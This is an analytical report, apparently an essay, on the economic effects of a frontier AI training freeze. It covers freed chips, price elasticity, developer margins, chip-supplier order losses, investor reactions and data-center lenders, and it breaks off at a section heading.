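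In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) used the index and chip sales to find that the world's capacity for agent tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the total stock and owners retired few chips, new chips added 3.6 times the previous year's inference capacity but only 1.6 times its computing capacity. Per H100-equivalent, the new chips would therefore have about 2.25 times the old chips' capacity for agent tasks.

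So it matters which chips a developer uses for research. Suppose it has 1 million H100-equivalents of new chips and 1 million of old ones, and uses one group for R&D and the other to serve customers. A freeze would idle half of this compute in either case. If the new chips were doing the R&D, moving them to serving would multiply the capacity for agent tasks by 3.25. If the old chips were doing it, moving them would multiply capacity by only 1.44.

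## Would demand for existing models use the freed chips?

A scope B freeze would free the chips that frontier developers use for R&D, about 18% to 27% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If anyone could use them, all other AI work would have to grow by 22% to 37% to fill them. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 22% to 37% in about two to three and a half months. If only the frontier developers' own customers could use the chips, serving would have to grow to 2 to 2.5 times its previous level, because R&D uses 50% to 60% of those developers' compute. A scope A freeze would leave far fewer chips in need of a new use, since researchers could use most of the freed chips for experiments.

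### Signs of a shortage

Computing was scarce in the first half of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described clusters as hard to rent. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% by May, and prices for some newer chips rose much faster. The venture investor Tunguz, using an index from the data company Ornn, reported that the price of renting an Nvidia B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later.

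The shortage also affected customers. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars*, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and OpenAI responded to Anthropic's peak-hour caps by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic was still rationing usage in the autumn, though less tightly. In a statement quoted by Reece (2026), it set Claude Code's weekly limits from September 14 at 25% above the old standard, which was 17% below the temporary limits they replaced.

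Rental prices in the autumn are harder to interpret. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) puts Ornn's B200 price at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's own index rose less, from $5.52 to $6.62. But prices had also fallen from a peak. Parekh reports that Ornn's price was down about 9% since early November for the B200 and 24% since mid-October for the newer B300. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, which SpaceX then offered at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

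Elon Musk replied that prices were falling only for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, and that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has an interest in saying this. If he is right, demand is strongest for the kind of cluster that frontier training needs, and a freeze would remove that demand.

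In November the US government blocked Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia, which offers a small test of what happens when chips are freed. The head of the cloud company General Compute estimated that this might return about 1 gigawatt of computing to the market, and told TechCrunch that prices had hardly changed, according to Сизов. Ornn saw one small dip in prices. These signs are encouraging, but only a few weeks have passed, and a scope B freeze at the end of 2025 would have freed roughly 3 to 5 gigawatts.

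### How fast could demand catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about 10-fold, based on rough measures of the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together. Epoch AI calls the comparison highly uncertain because the token counts mix small models with large ones and prices changed over the same period.

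Suppose a freeze doubles the capacity available for serving, new chips keep arriving, and prices stay the same. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand catches up in about eight months. If demand grows only 5-fold, it takes 22 months. If demand grows more slowly than supply, it never catches up, and prices have to fall.

The current level of demand is weaker evidence than its growth that existing models would use the freed chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers process a total of about 5 billion tokens per second. Most of those are tokens that models read. With eight tokens read for each one written, models would be writing about 560 million per second. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of the newest Nvidia racks at the end of 2025, running the trillion-parameter open-weight model Kimi K2.6, could have generated 20 billion tokens per second for short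 requests but only 500 million with long agent histories. The 2026 shortage was therefore probably concentrated in agent work and larger models, and some of the chips were busy with research.

The shortage was also worst at certain hours. Anthropic schedules training outside peak hours, according to a source quoted by Axios, so some of the chip time that a freeze would release comes when customers need it least. Agents could use part of that time, because a task that runs overnight can wait for a free chip.

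Existing models still had room to gain users. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which about 47% of software developers used AI every day. That share has probably risen since, but a developer who starts using AI this year adds demand even if the model hasn't changed.

### What lower prices would do

If demand at current prices didn't fill the chips, their owners would cut prices. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. When prices fall by a fifth, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much, so use has to grow by 25% for spending to hold. For larger changes, a common simplification is to treat the elasticity, ε, as constant:

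use ∝ price^(−ε)

spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

| Elasticity | Use after a 20% price cut | Spending after a 20% price cut | Price cut needed to double use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | 75% |
| 1 | +25% | No change | 50% |
| 2 | +56% | +25% | 29% |

The last column shows what it would take to keep every chip busy if a freeze doubled serving capacity overnight. With all the chips in use, customers would pay half as much in total as before if the elasticity were 0.5, and 41% more if it were 2.

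Recent prices are some evidence of which row is closest. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged this year, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for market share. Use surged, but spending slowed sharply. The lead economist at Ramp, which can see what businesses buy because it issues corporate cards, told Phillips that the heaviest AI users were slowing their spending the most.

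Parekh shows Anthropic's token prices falling by 49% after late August, so customers would have had to use 96% more tokens to spend the same amount. If anything, such figures overstate the elasticity, because some of the extra use came from new customers and better models and would have happened at the old prices. If spending slowed despite these additions, the response to price alone may be weak. However, spending may still have been growing, only more slowly, and part of the fall in price may reflect customers choosing cheaper models. The evidence suggests an elasticity near or below 1, but it isn't conclusive.

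### Why demand might stall

Much of the growth in demand has come with new models. Tunguz found that every major release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump in B200 prices, but this is weak evidence because releases were so frequent that almost any jump would fall near one. Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI, which reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand for coding and agents grew rapidly.

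In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to sudden success in "really just one use case, software development". If the next big use needs a more capable model, a freeze would prevent it. Programmers could then reach the point where cheaper tokens no longer led them to use more, and no other group would be ready to add demand in their place.

ChatGPT is one good example of a popular product growing without a new model. Its free users had GPT-3.5 from the launch in November 2022 until May 2024. The service reached about 100 million weekly users in its first year, although web traffic dipped in summer 2023. A new product has more room to grow than one with a billion users, so the example shows only that adoption can continue for a year or more while the model stays much the same.

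Efficiency could also reduce the need for chips. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year, with a range from 9 to 900. If computing needs fell as fast as prices, use would have to grow 50-fold in a year to keep the same chips busy. But much of that decline comes from training smaller models that match older, larger ones. Under scope B, frontier developers couldn't train these smaller models, but other companies could, and some of those companies' models would take customers from frontier developers.

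The remaining way to improve efficiency is better serving software. One common technique, speculative decoding, resembles multi-token prediction but uses a separate small model to draft the tokens. Epoch AI estimates that it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 and thinks most major providers already use it. A strict freeze might also forbid training a better drafting model. So efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a freeze than it does now, which would help keep chips in use.

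Price competition works the other way, because developers now compete partly by releasing better models and would have to rely more on price under a freeze. Evans already expects model developers to become low-margin suppliers of a commodity. If a freeze allowed other companies to keep training open-weight models, the pressure on prices would be stronger, because those models could catch up with frontier models that were no longer improving.

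### Who would pay?

Existing models could keep the freed chips busy and still earn the chips' owners less than they expected. Investors currently pay for some R&D compute. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue and spent $8.8 billion on inference and $15 billion on R&D, including staff pay. About $9 billion of the R&D spending went to compute. Investors covered the loss because they expected future models to earn far more. They would have little reason to spend the same money subsidizing lower prices for existing models.

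Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, by contrast, was 1.72 times its compute bill, so it already covered the company's research chips. But even a profitable company doesn't keep renting chips it has no use for, and Anthropic could return those it rents from SpaceX at 90 days' notice.

The table shows estimates of what each company would have left after paying for compute in the first year of a scope B freeze. OpenAI's column uses 2025 figures. Anthropic's column uses third-quarter figures multiplied by four, assuming that serving took 30% of its compute, which is consistent with its first-half share. None of the cases includes growth in use.

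| First year, $ billion left after compute | OpenAI, 2025 scale | Anthropic, late-2026 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue holds, R&D chips given up | 4.3 | 56 |
| Revenue holds, R&D chips idle but still paid for | −4.7 | 28 |
| Revenue falls 20%, R&D chips given up | 1.7 | 42 |
| Revenue falls 20%, R&D chips idle but still paid for | −7.3 | 15 |

The second row is also the position before the freeze. The companies have to cover all their other spending from these amounts. During the four months when GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI spent about $1.7 billion on staff, marketing and administration outside R&D, against $6 billion of revenue. At that ratio, these costs would reduce the best case of $4.3 billion to about $0.6 billion. Microsoft's share of revenue, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about 20%, would turn that into a $2 billion loss. Researchers' pay would add to the loss until they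 left or moved to other work.

OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2025, so its present finances could be much better or worse than this. Still, the comparison shows that a developer with a low gross margin would roughly break even at best, while one with a high margin would become very profitable if it could get out of its leases. If most of Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, the company's results would stay closer to those in the second and fourth rows.

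Both companies would benefit if their models stayed in use longer. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before it released GPT-5, and the model earned about $2 billion in gross profit before OpenAI replaced it. At that rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the R&D spending. Dubach recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a future in which training costs level off and companies profit from their last generation of models. A freeze would impose this by law, but price competition could take away much of the profit.

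Free users could also become a source of new revenue. OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion serving them in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertising to ChatGPT users could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users. Advertising also wouldn't require a new model. But OpenAI would have needed to double its revenue to about $26 billion to fill its R&D chips at 2025 prices and margins.

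Developers and chip owners would also want different things. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that public investors will demand wider margins from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a freeze, the easiest way to widen them would be to return chips and stop subsidizing customers, which would leave more chips without users. A developer stuck with long contracts would instead accept almost any price that covered electricity and other running costs, because it would be paying for the chips anyway.

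### What happened when Ethereum stopped mining

A different computing workload ended almost instantly on September 15, 2022. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in the cryptocurrency ether. Until then, "miners" ran graphics cards around the clock, competing to add entries to the ledger and earn new ether. That day, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people pledge ether they already own.

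At its peak, the Ethereum network made roughly 900 trillion guesses per second. A good graphics card typically made about 60 million, so the total was equivalent to about 15 million cards. The actual number was somewhat lower because specialized machines did part of the work. After Ethereum mining ended, the cards could still mine other currencies, but for very little money. Ethereum had been paying miners more than $20 million a day, while Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative, paid well under $1 million. That reward did not grow with the number of miners, so each earned less as others joined, and many switched off their machines or sold their cards.

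Most of the fall in graphics-card prices came before Ethereum mining ended in September 2022. Popular cards that had sold for about twice their list price in 2021 were close to list price by the summer of 2022, and used cards kept getting cheaper that autumn. Nvidia's revenue from gaming products, which included most of the cards miners bought, fell in a similar pattern.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Gaming revenue |
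|---|---|
| May 1, 2022 | $3.62 billion |
| July 31, 2022 | $2.04 billion |
| October 30, 2022 (includes the switch) | $1.57 billion |
| January 29, 2023 | $1.83 billion |
| April 30, 2023 | $2.24 billion |

About three-quarters of the drop from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion happened before the switch. Ether had lost about two-thirds of its value since November 2021, which made mining much less profitable. The pandemic boom in gaming was over, inflation had left buyers with less to spend, and shops had too many old cards just before Nvidia launched a new generation. Nvidia shipped less so that shops could clear their stock. It told investors it couldn't measure how much of the decline came from mining.

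The switch may still have caused part of the earlier fall, because miners knew it was coming and had little reason to buy a card that would lose its main use within months. Similarly, a freeze that legislators debated for a year could affect chip purchases before it began. Nvidia's data-center revenue, which barely depended on mining, stayed between $3.6 billion and $3.9 billion in each quarter of 2022.

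AI chips freed by a training freeze would have better prospects for reuse than mining cards did. Most could serve models with little conversion, while mining cards had too little memory and links that were too slow for much data-center work. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, became an AI cloud largely by buying different chips. Spending on AI can also grow when prices fall, whereas miners shared a fixed reward. But miners took a loss on the cards they sold, even though gamers, the main alternative users, bought them once they were cheap enough.

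## How far would chip orders fall, and which suppliers would lose most?

Orders for AI chips would probably fall by a larger percentage than the share of computing capacity idled by the freeze. Companies buy new chips mainly to add to the ones they have, so sales depend on how much more computing people will want next year. When a freeze moves a research chip to serving customers, someone no longer needs to buy a new chip for that work.

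### From idled chips to lost orders

If an installed base of 100 chips tripled in a year, as the world's AI compute did in 2025, suppliers would sell 200 chips that year. Suppose 20 of the original 100 were used for frontier R&D and a freeze stopped that work, while all other work still tripled, from 80 chips to 240. Customers would already have 100 chips, so they would need only 140 new ones, and suppliers would lose 60 orders, or 30%. Of those 60 chips, 40 would have been for expanding R&D, and the 20 chips freed by the freeze would replace the other 20.

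For other cases, let r be the idled share, g the factor by which the installed base would grow in a year without a freeze, and h the factor by which all other work grows after the freeze begins. In the first year:

fall in orders = 1 − [(1 − r)h − 1] ÷ (g − 1)

Orders can't go below zero, so the fall is never more than 100%.

| Idled share (r) | Growth without a freeze (g) | Growth of other work (h) | Fall in first-year orders |
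|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| 33% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | 70% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |

A slower-growing industry loses a larger share of its orders because the freed chips cover more of a smaller year's growth. The formula can also be written as a sum of two parts:

fall in orders = (g − h) ÷ (g − 1) + rh ÷ (g − 1)

The first part comes from slower growth in other work and would exist even if the freeze idled no chips. If other work doubles instead of tripling, slower growth accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points and the idled chips for 20.

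The next table applies the formula to the idled shares estimated earlier for each scope of freeze, with g = 3.

| Scope of freeze | Idled share | Fall if other work triples | Fall if other work doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large final runs | 2% to 6% | 3% to 9% | 52% to 56% |
| B: all frontier R&D | 18% to 27% | 27% to 41% | 68% to 77% |
| C: all training of large models | 24% to 49% | 36% to 74% | 74% to 99% |

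Chip companies could therefore lose more from a scope A freeze that slowed demand growth than from a scope B freeze that didn't. But demand growth is least likely to slow under scope A, because developers could keep improving their smaller models.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and they cover only the first year. If other work keeps tripling each year, the loss in the second year is 20%, the same as the idled share, because no freed chips are left to reuse. If other work only doubles each year, the loss grows from 70% in the first year to 73% in the second.

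The formula assumes that nobody retires old chips. If owners replaced 10 of every 100 chips each year with or without a freeze, the 30% fall would shrink to 29%. Replacement matters more when growth is slow and would reduce the 60% fall in the table to 50%.

It also assumes that every freed chip can do other work. If half of the 20 research chips couldn't, customers would order 150 new chips instead of 140, and the fall in orders would be 25%. Chips that couldn't be reused would hurt their owners but help the companies that sell new ones.

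The formula measures computing capacity, not revenue. Chip companies would probably have to cut prices as well, so their revenue would fall further than their orders.

### How a waiting list would soften the fall

In August 2026, customers couldn't buy all the chips they wanted, although the example so far has assumed they could. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected revenue to grow by 70% in its next fiscal year, while customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, told analysts that supply was limiting the company's growth.

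On those figures, Nvidia could meet 1.7 ÷ 2 = 85% of next year's demand. In the example of 100 chips, customers would want about 235 new chips, but suppliers could make only 200. If customers got all 235, they would have 335 chips at the end of the year, 67 of them doing R&D. A freeze would leave 268 chips' worth of other work, so customers would order 168 chips beyond the 100 they already had. Sales would fall from 200 to 168, or 16%, about half as much as without a waiting list.

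This may be too optimistic. Customers who expect a shortage sometimes order more than they need, and may cancel the extra orders when chips become easier to get. Much of the unmet demand may also come from the developers that a freeze would restrict. Supply may be catching up, too. Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If demand hadn't changed since August, the fall would be 19% instead of 16%.

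### Nvidia

Nvidia has the most to lose in dollars. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and 93% of that came from data centers. Wheatley reports that Nvidia expected $130 billion in the following quarter. That would bring its revenue to about $424 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027, and 75% growth would bring it to about $740 billion the year after.

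A 30% fall from that forecast would leave Nvidia with about $520 billion in revenue, still 22% more than this year. Investors would be very disappointed, but the company would be selling more chips than ever. A 70% fall would leave about $220 billion, roughly half of this year's revenue.

Nvidia sells to many kinds of customers besides frontier developers. Hyperscalers account for about half of its data-center sales, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026), and specialist AI clouds, startups, governments and other companies buy the rest. Colette Kress, the finance chief, expects AI labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, and says that others could use its platform if a lab changed its plans. If the labs used 50% to 60% of their chips for R&D, a scope B freeze would directly remove 12% to 15% of Nvidia's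 sales. Reuse of the labs' existing chips would add to the loss, as would lost orders from Meta's AI lab if Kress was counting Meta as a hyperscaler.

Some of the labs' demand reaches Nvidia through cloud companies. In its quarterly report for the period to July 26, Nvidia (2026) estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" (OpenAI's description of itself) accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers. A cloud company's chip orders can therefore depend on a frontier developer's research budget.

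Nvidia's high margins would give it some protection, and a price war during a freeze might hurt its rivals more. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to supply. If Nvidia cut the price by a fifth, its margin would still be 69%. A competitor that started with a margin of 50% and made the same cut would be left with 37.5%.

Nvidia's long-term purchase commitments are a bigger weakness than they were a year ago. They stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to a company commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia reported that they rose to $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. By November they had reached $390 billion (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

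In October 2025, these commitments equaled a little over three times what Nvidia spent in a quarter to supply its products. A year later they equaled more than 13 times that amount. At the sales and margins Nvidia expects next year, $390 billion would cover its supply costs for nearly two years. If sales were 30% below the forecast, it would cover more than two and a half years, and some parts might be out of date before Nvidia could use them. Nvidia warns investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand is lower than expected.

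Nvidia has also taken on some of its customers' risks. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The largest customer guarantee, capped at $105 billion, supports OpenAI's 20-year leases on data centers in Pike County, Ohio. Each part of the guarantee takes effect when a lease begins, and Nvidia doesn't expect the first data centers to enter service before its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. A freeze in 2027 would therefore come before any of the guarantee took effect, but OpenAI could still be in financial trouble when the leases began.

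A fall in demand would affect another $36 billion of commitments sooner. Nvidia has promised certain AI clouds, usually for six years, that it will pay for computing they can't sell to anyone else. If a freeze left those clouds with idle servers, Nvidia would have to pay for them or use them itself. It also had $99 billion of equity investments in July, including stakes in frontier developers. Gains on its shareholdings made up about 17% of its pretax income in the first half of the fiscal year, and a freeze could turn those gains into losses.

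One risk disclosure in Nvidia's report comes close to describing a training freeze. Nvidia says governments are considering, and have sometimes imposed, restrictions on "the hardware, software, and systems used to develop frontier foundation models". It says such rules could delay or block customers' installation of new systems, but gives no estimate of the cost. Nvidia also warns that the US government could restrict exports of networking products to prevent foreign companies from building large clusters for frontier training.

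Networking is probably the part of Nvidia's business that depends most on training. In the quarter ending in October 2025, it brought in $8.2 billion, about 16% of data-center revenue. Some of that equipment connects chips within a rack, which is also useful for inference, so a training freeze would put only part of that revenue at risk.

### Broadcom and AMD

Most of Nvidia's large competitors and suppliers depend less on AI than it does. The table shows how much revenue each company would lose if its AI orders fell 30% and its other business didn't change. Nvidia's figure is from late 2026. The other figures are older, and those companies' AI sales have grown quickly since then, so their losses would now be larger.

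| Company | AI share of revenue | Period | Revenue lost if AI orders fall 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 93% (data centers) | Quarter to October 2026 | 28% |
| AMD | At most 48% (data centers, including ordinary server processors) | 2025 | At most 14% |
| Broadcom | About 31% | Fiscal 2025 | 9% |
| TSMC | High teens (AI accelerators) | 2025 | About 5% |
| Micron | About 18% (HBM only) | Quarter to August 2025 | 5% |

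Broadcom helps other companies turn their own chip designs into products and also sells networking chips. Its best-known AI product is Google's TPUs. Broadcom had about $64 billion of revenue in fiscal 2025, including $20 billion from AI and $27 billion from software. In December 2025 it reported $73 billion of AI orders for delivery over the next 18 months, which means many customers had committed well over a year ahead.

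Those customers are unusually involved in frontier training. They include Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to develop 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators with Broadcom. A developer with half of its chips in R&D could stop buying for a while and use its research chips to serve customers. For example, if its installed base and its other work would both have quadrupled in a year without a freeze, its orders would fall by 67% under the formula. Google is a steadier customer because it also uses TPUs for search, advertising and cloud services.

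Custom chips are also harder to sell to someone else. If OpenAI canceled an order for Nvidia chips, Nvidia could offer them to thousands of other companies, but a chip Broadcom developed for OpenAI might have no other customer unless OpenAI was willing to rent it out. But a chip designed for serving models, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, might be in greater demand during a freeze.

AMD has a larger business outside AI, selling processors for personal computers, game consoles and ordinary servers. Its data-center revenue of $16.6 billion in 2025 included substantial sales of server processors. But much of its expected growth in AI depends on frontier developers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. A freeze could delay the later deliveries, and AMD would then have to win other customers from Nvidia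 while Nvidia was cutting prices.

### Foundries, memory makers and ASML

TSMC manufactures chips for nearly all of these designers, so it would lose orders whichever of them lost the most sales. But it also makes the main processors for most high-end phones and many computers. It told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. If that share has since risen to 30%, a 30% fall in AI orders would cost TSMC 9% of its revenue.

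An advanced chip takes several months to manufacture and package, so TSMC would still have AI work to finish after a freeze began. It could switch many of its production lines to phone and computer chips, which often use the same manufacturing processes. The packaging lines that join processors to HBM would be harder to fill. New factories are a greater risk because they take two to three years to build, so TSMC has to decide on them long before it knows how many chips customers will want.

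Memory makers would enter a freeze with long contracts in place. By August, Nvidia's memory commitments had reached $160 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*), more than four times Micron's entire fiscal 2025 revenue of about $37 billion. By December 2025, Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. If contracts like these are binding, Nvidia would bear much of the first year's loss, and the memory makers would take losses when the contracts came up for renewal.

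SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could also use their factories for ordinary memory, which is in short supply partly because HBM takes up so much capacity. Nvidia reports that high memory prices slowed sales of consumer PCs in the summer of 2026, so some buyers are waiting for prices to fall. But the extra supply would lower the price for all of the memory makers' customers. Suppose HBM uses 25% of the industry's memory wafers and HBM orders drop 30%. If makers moved the freed capacity to ordinary memory, they would have 10% more of it to sell, and even a modest drop in price could cost them more than the lost HBM orders.

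The shift from training to serving would partly help HBM suppliers, since customers who bought new chips during a freeze might want more HBM with each one.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It sells to TSMC and the memory makers, not to AI companies. Its sales depend on how much these customers expand their factories, which depends on how fast chip orders are growing. The loss can therefore grow again at this stage of the supply chain.

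In the example of 100 chips, suppliers had sold 67 the year before. Without a freeze they would need enough new machines to raise yearly output by 133 chips, to 200. With a 30% fall in orders they would have to raise it by only 73, to 140, so they would need 45% fewer new machines. If orders fell by 70%, to 60 chips, the existing factories would already have more capacity than needed, and suppliers would buy no new machines for AI chips.

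This exaggerates ASML's risk, because a large part of the yearly growth in computing comes from faster chips and doesn't require more factories. ASML's machines also make chips for phones, cars and PCs. The company ended 2025 with unfilled orders worth about €39 billion, or 14 months of sales at that year's rate, so a short freeze might end before its revenue fell. A longer freeze could do more damage, since chipmakers with spare capacity can put off buying machines for years.

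### Two earlier shocks

Investors first had serious doubts about demand for AI chips in January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best public models. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at under $6 million. Investors reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, developers might buy far fewer chips.

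On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. TSMC's US-listed shares fell 13%. Nvidia recovered more than 40% of its loss the next day, and by February 20 its share price was within 2% of its level before the fall. The price then dropped again for other reasons, including new US tariffs, and didn't pass that level until June.

Orders did not fall. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta announced or repeated plans for higher spending around the same time, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $44.1 billion and $46.7 billion in the next two quarters. DeepSeek had found a cheaper way to train, but developers could use the savings to train better models, and a capable free model brought in more users. A freeze would prevent that further training and limit the growth in users, so the episode is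 poor evidence that orders would hold up under one. It does show that a large one-day fall in share prices can be a bad guide to later sales.

The second shock came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for parts it had agreed to buy.

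Washington began granting licenses that August, but the Chinese government then restricted purchases. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift, which also reports Huang's estimate that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. Nvidia's total revenue still reached $57 billion that quarter because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. In August 2026 Nvidia reported revenue up 106% from a year earlier, even though the same report described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-center computing market.

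The H20 ban shows how a waiting list can absorb lost orders. But it was a milder shock than a freeze would be, because it left the H20s already in China in use and put no used chips on the market elsewhere. It also cost Nvidia about 15% of one quarter's potential sales, while a scope B freeze could cost 30% or more for a year.

Nvidia's H20 write-down gives a rough idea of what canceled orders might cost. It equaled about 63% of the H20 sales Nvidia would have made that quarter without the ban. If a freeze cut the revenue Nvidia expects next fiscal year by 30%, it would lose about $56 billion a quarter. At the same ratio, the write-down would be $35 billion, which Nvidia could afford, since its operating income was $77.5 billion in its latest quarter. But Nvidia's commitments are now about four times as large, relative to its costs, as they were in October 2025. If the write-down grew in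 proportion, it would be around $140 billion, or nearly two quarters' operating income. The true figure would depend on how much Nvidia could sell to other customers, which was rarely possible with the H20.

### How investors reacted to calls for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in model development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Chip shares fell sharply when US markets opened on Monday, September 14. The table compares that day's closing prices with those from the day of the DeepSeek fall. The September 14 prices come from *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经.

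| Company | January 27, 2025 | September 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% | −3.4% |
| Broadcom | −17% | −4.8% |
| Micron | −12% | −5.3% |
| AMD | −6% | −4.4% |
| ASML | −6% | −7.3% |

Other suppliers did worse in September. Soitec, a French maker of specialized wafers, lost 12.6%, and Aixtron, a German maker of chip-production equipment, lost 11.2%. Sandisk, which makes flash memory, dropped about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The larger losses at ASML and Aixtron would make sense if investors expected slower growth to hurt equipment makers most. But ASML was among the least affected of these companies in the DeepSeek sell-off, so two days of prices don't establish a pattern.

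Chip buyers' shares did better than chip sellers'. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2% that morning, although Amazon fell. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, these companies could stop adding capacity and profit from their existing data centers. He predicted that they would all stop building and "just digest what they have." If a freeze idled 20% of compute, orders would stop completely only if other work grew by less than 25% a year, or if the hyperscalers stopped buying even though they were short of capacity. Growth below 25% would be a very sharp slowdown from recent rates.

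Dan Ives, another technology analyst, expected spending to continue. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China wasn't slowing at all. Meta could catch up this way if the slowdown were voluntary or covered only a few companies. A scope B freeze that bound every frontier developer would prevent that, though developers outside the frontier group could still catch up.

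It is uncertain how much of the September fall was due to Amodei's proposal. On the same day, oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected higher interest rates. Nvidia's shares had already fallen about 5% over the previous four trading days, during a period when several AI researchers issued warnings.

Even if the proposal caused the whole fall, investors didn't seem to think a freeze was likely. If they expected one to halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall would mean they had raised their estimate of the probability of a freeze by about seven percentage points. Nvidia lost $177 billion of market value that day, much less than the $442 billion it had gained on August 27 after forecasting 70% growth.

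Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly against slowing down. He praised a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, but told an audience on September 14 that people raising the alarm were presenting a false choice between rapid innovation and safety. Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, reports that Huang had also suggested the labs' warnings about AI hacking were partly a sales pitch. Huang had a strong financial reason to oppose a freeze, since Nvidia would be among the biggest losers, but his argument could still be right.

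By November, the calls for a slowdown had not visibly reduced Nvidia's orders. Its record quarter to October 25 included the September sell-off and both of OpenAI's training pauses, and it then raised its forecast for the following year. Luria had doubted from the start that the labs were slowing down, because they hadn't announced a moratorium on training and none of them was in a position to stop alone. OpenAI's pauses are a weak test of whether a slowdown would cut orders, because in August the company quickly found other research for most of the affected chips and so had little reason to cancel any orders.

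## What would a freeze do to data centers, power projects and their lenders?

A chipmaker that loses orders can make fewer chips, but the owner of a data center has usually borrowed to build it and repays the loan from rent that a customer has agreed to pay for years. A training freeze would hurt the owner only if the customer stopped paying, so the damage would depend on contracts as much as on the number of idle chips.

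### What Anthropic has promised to pay

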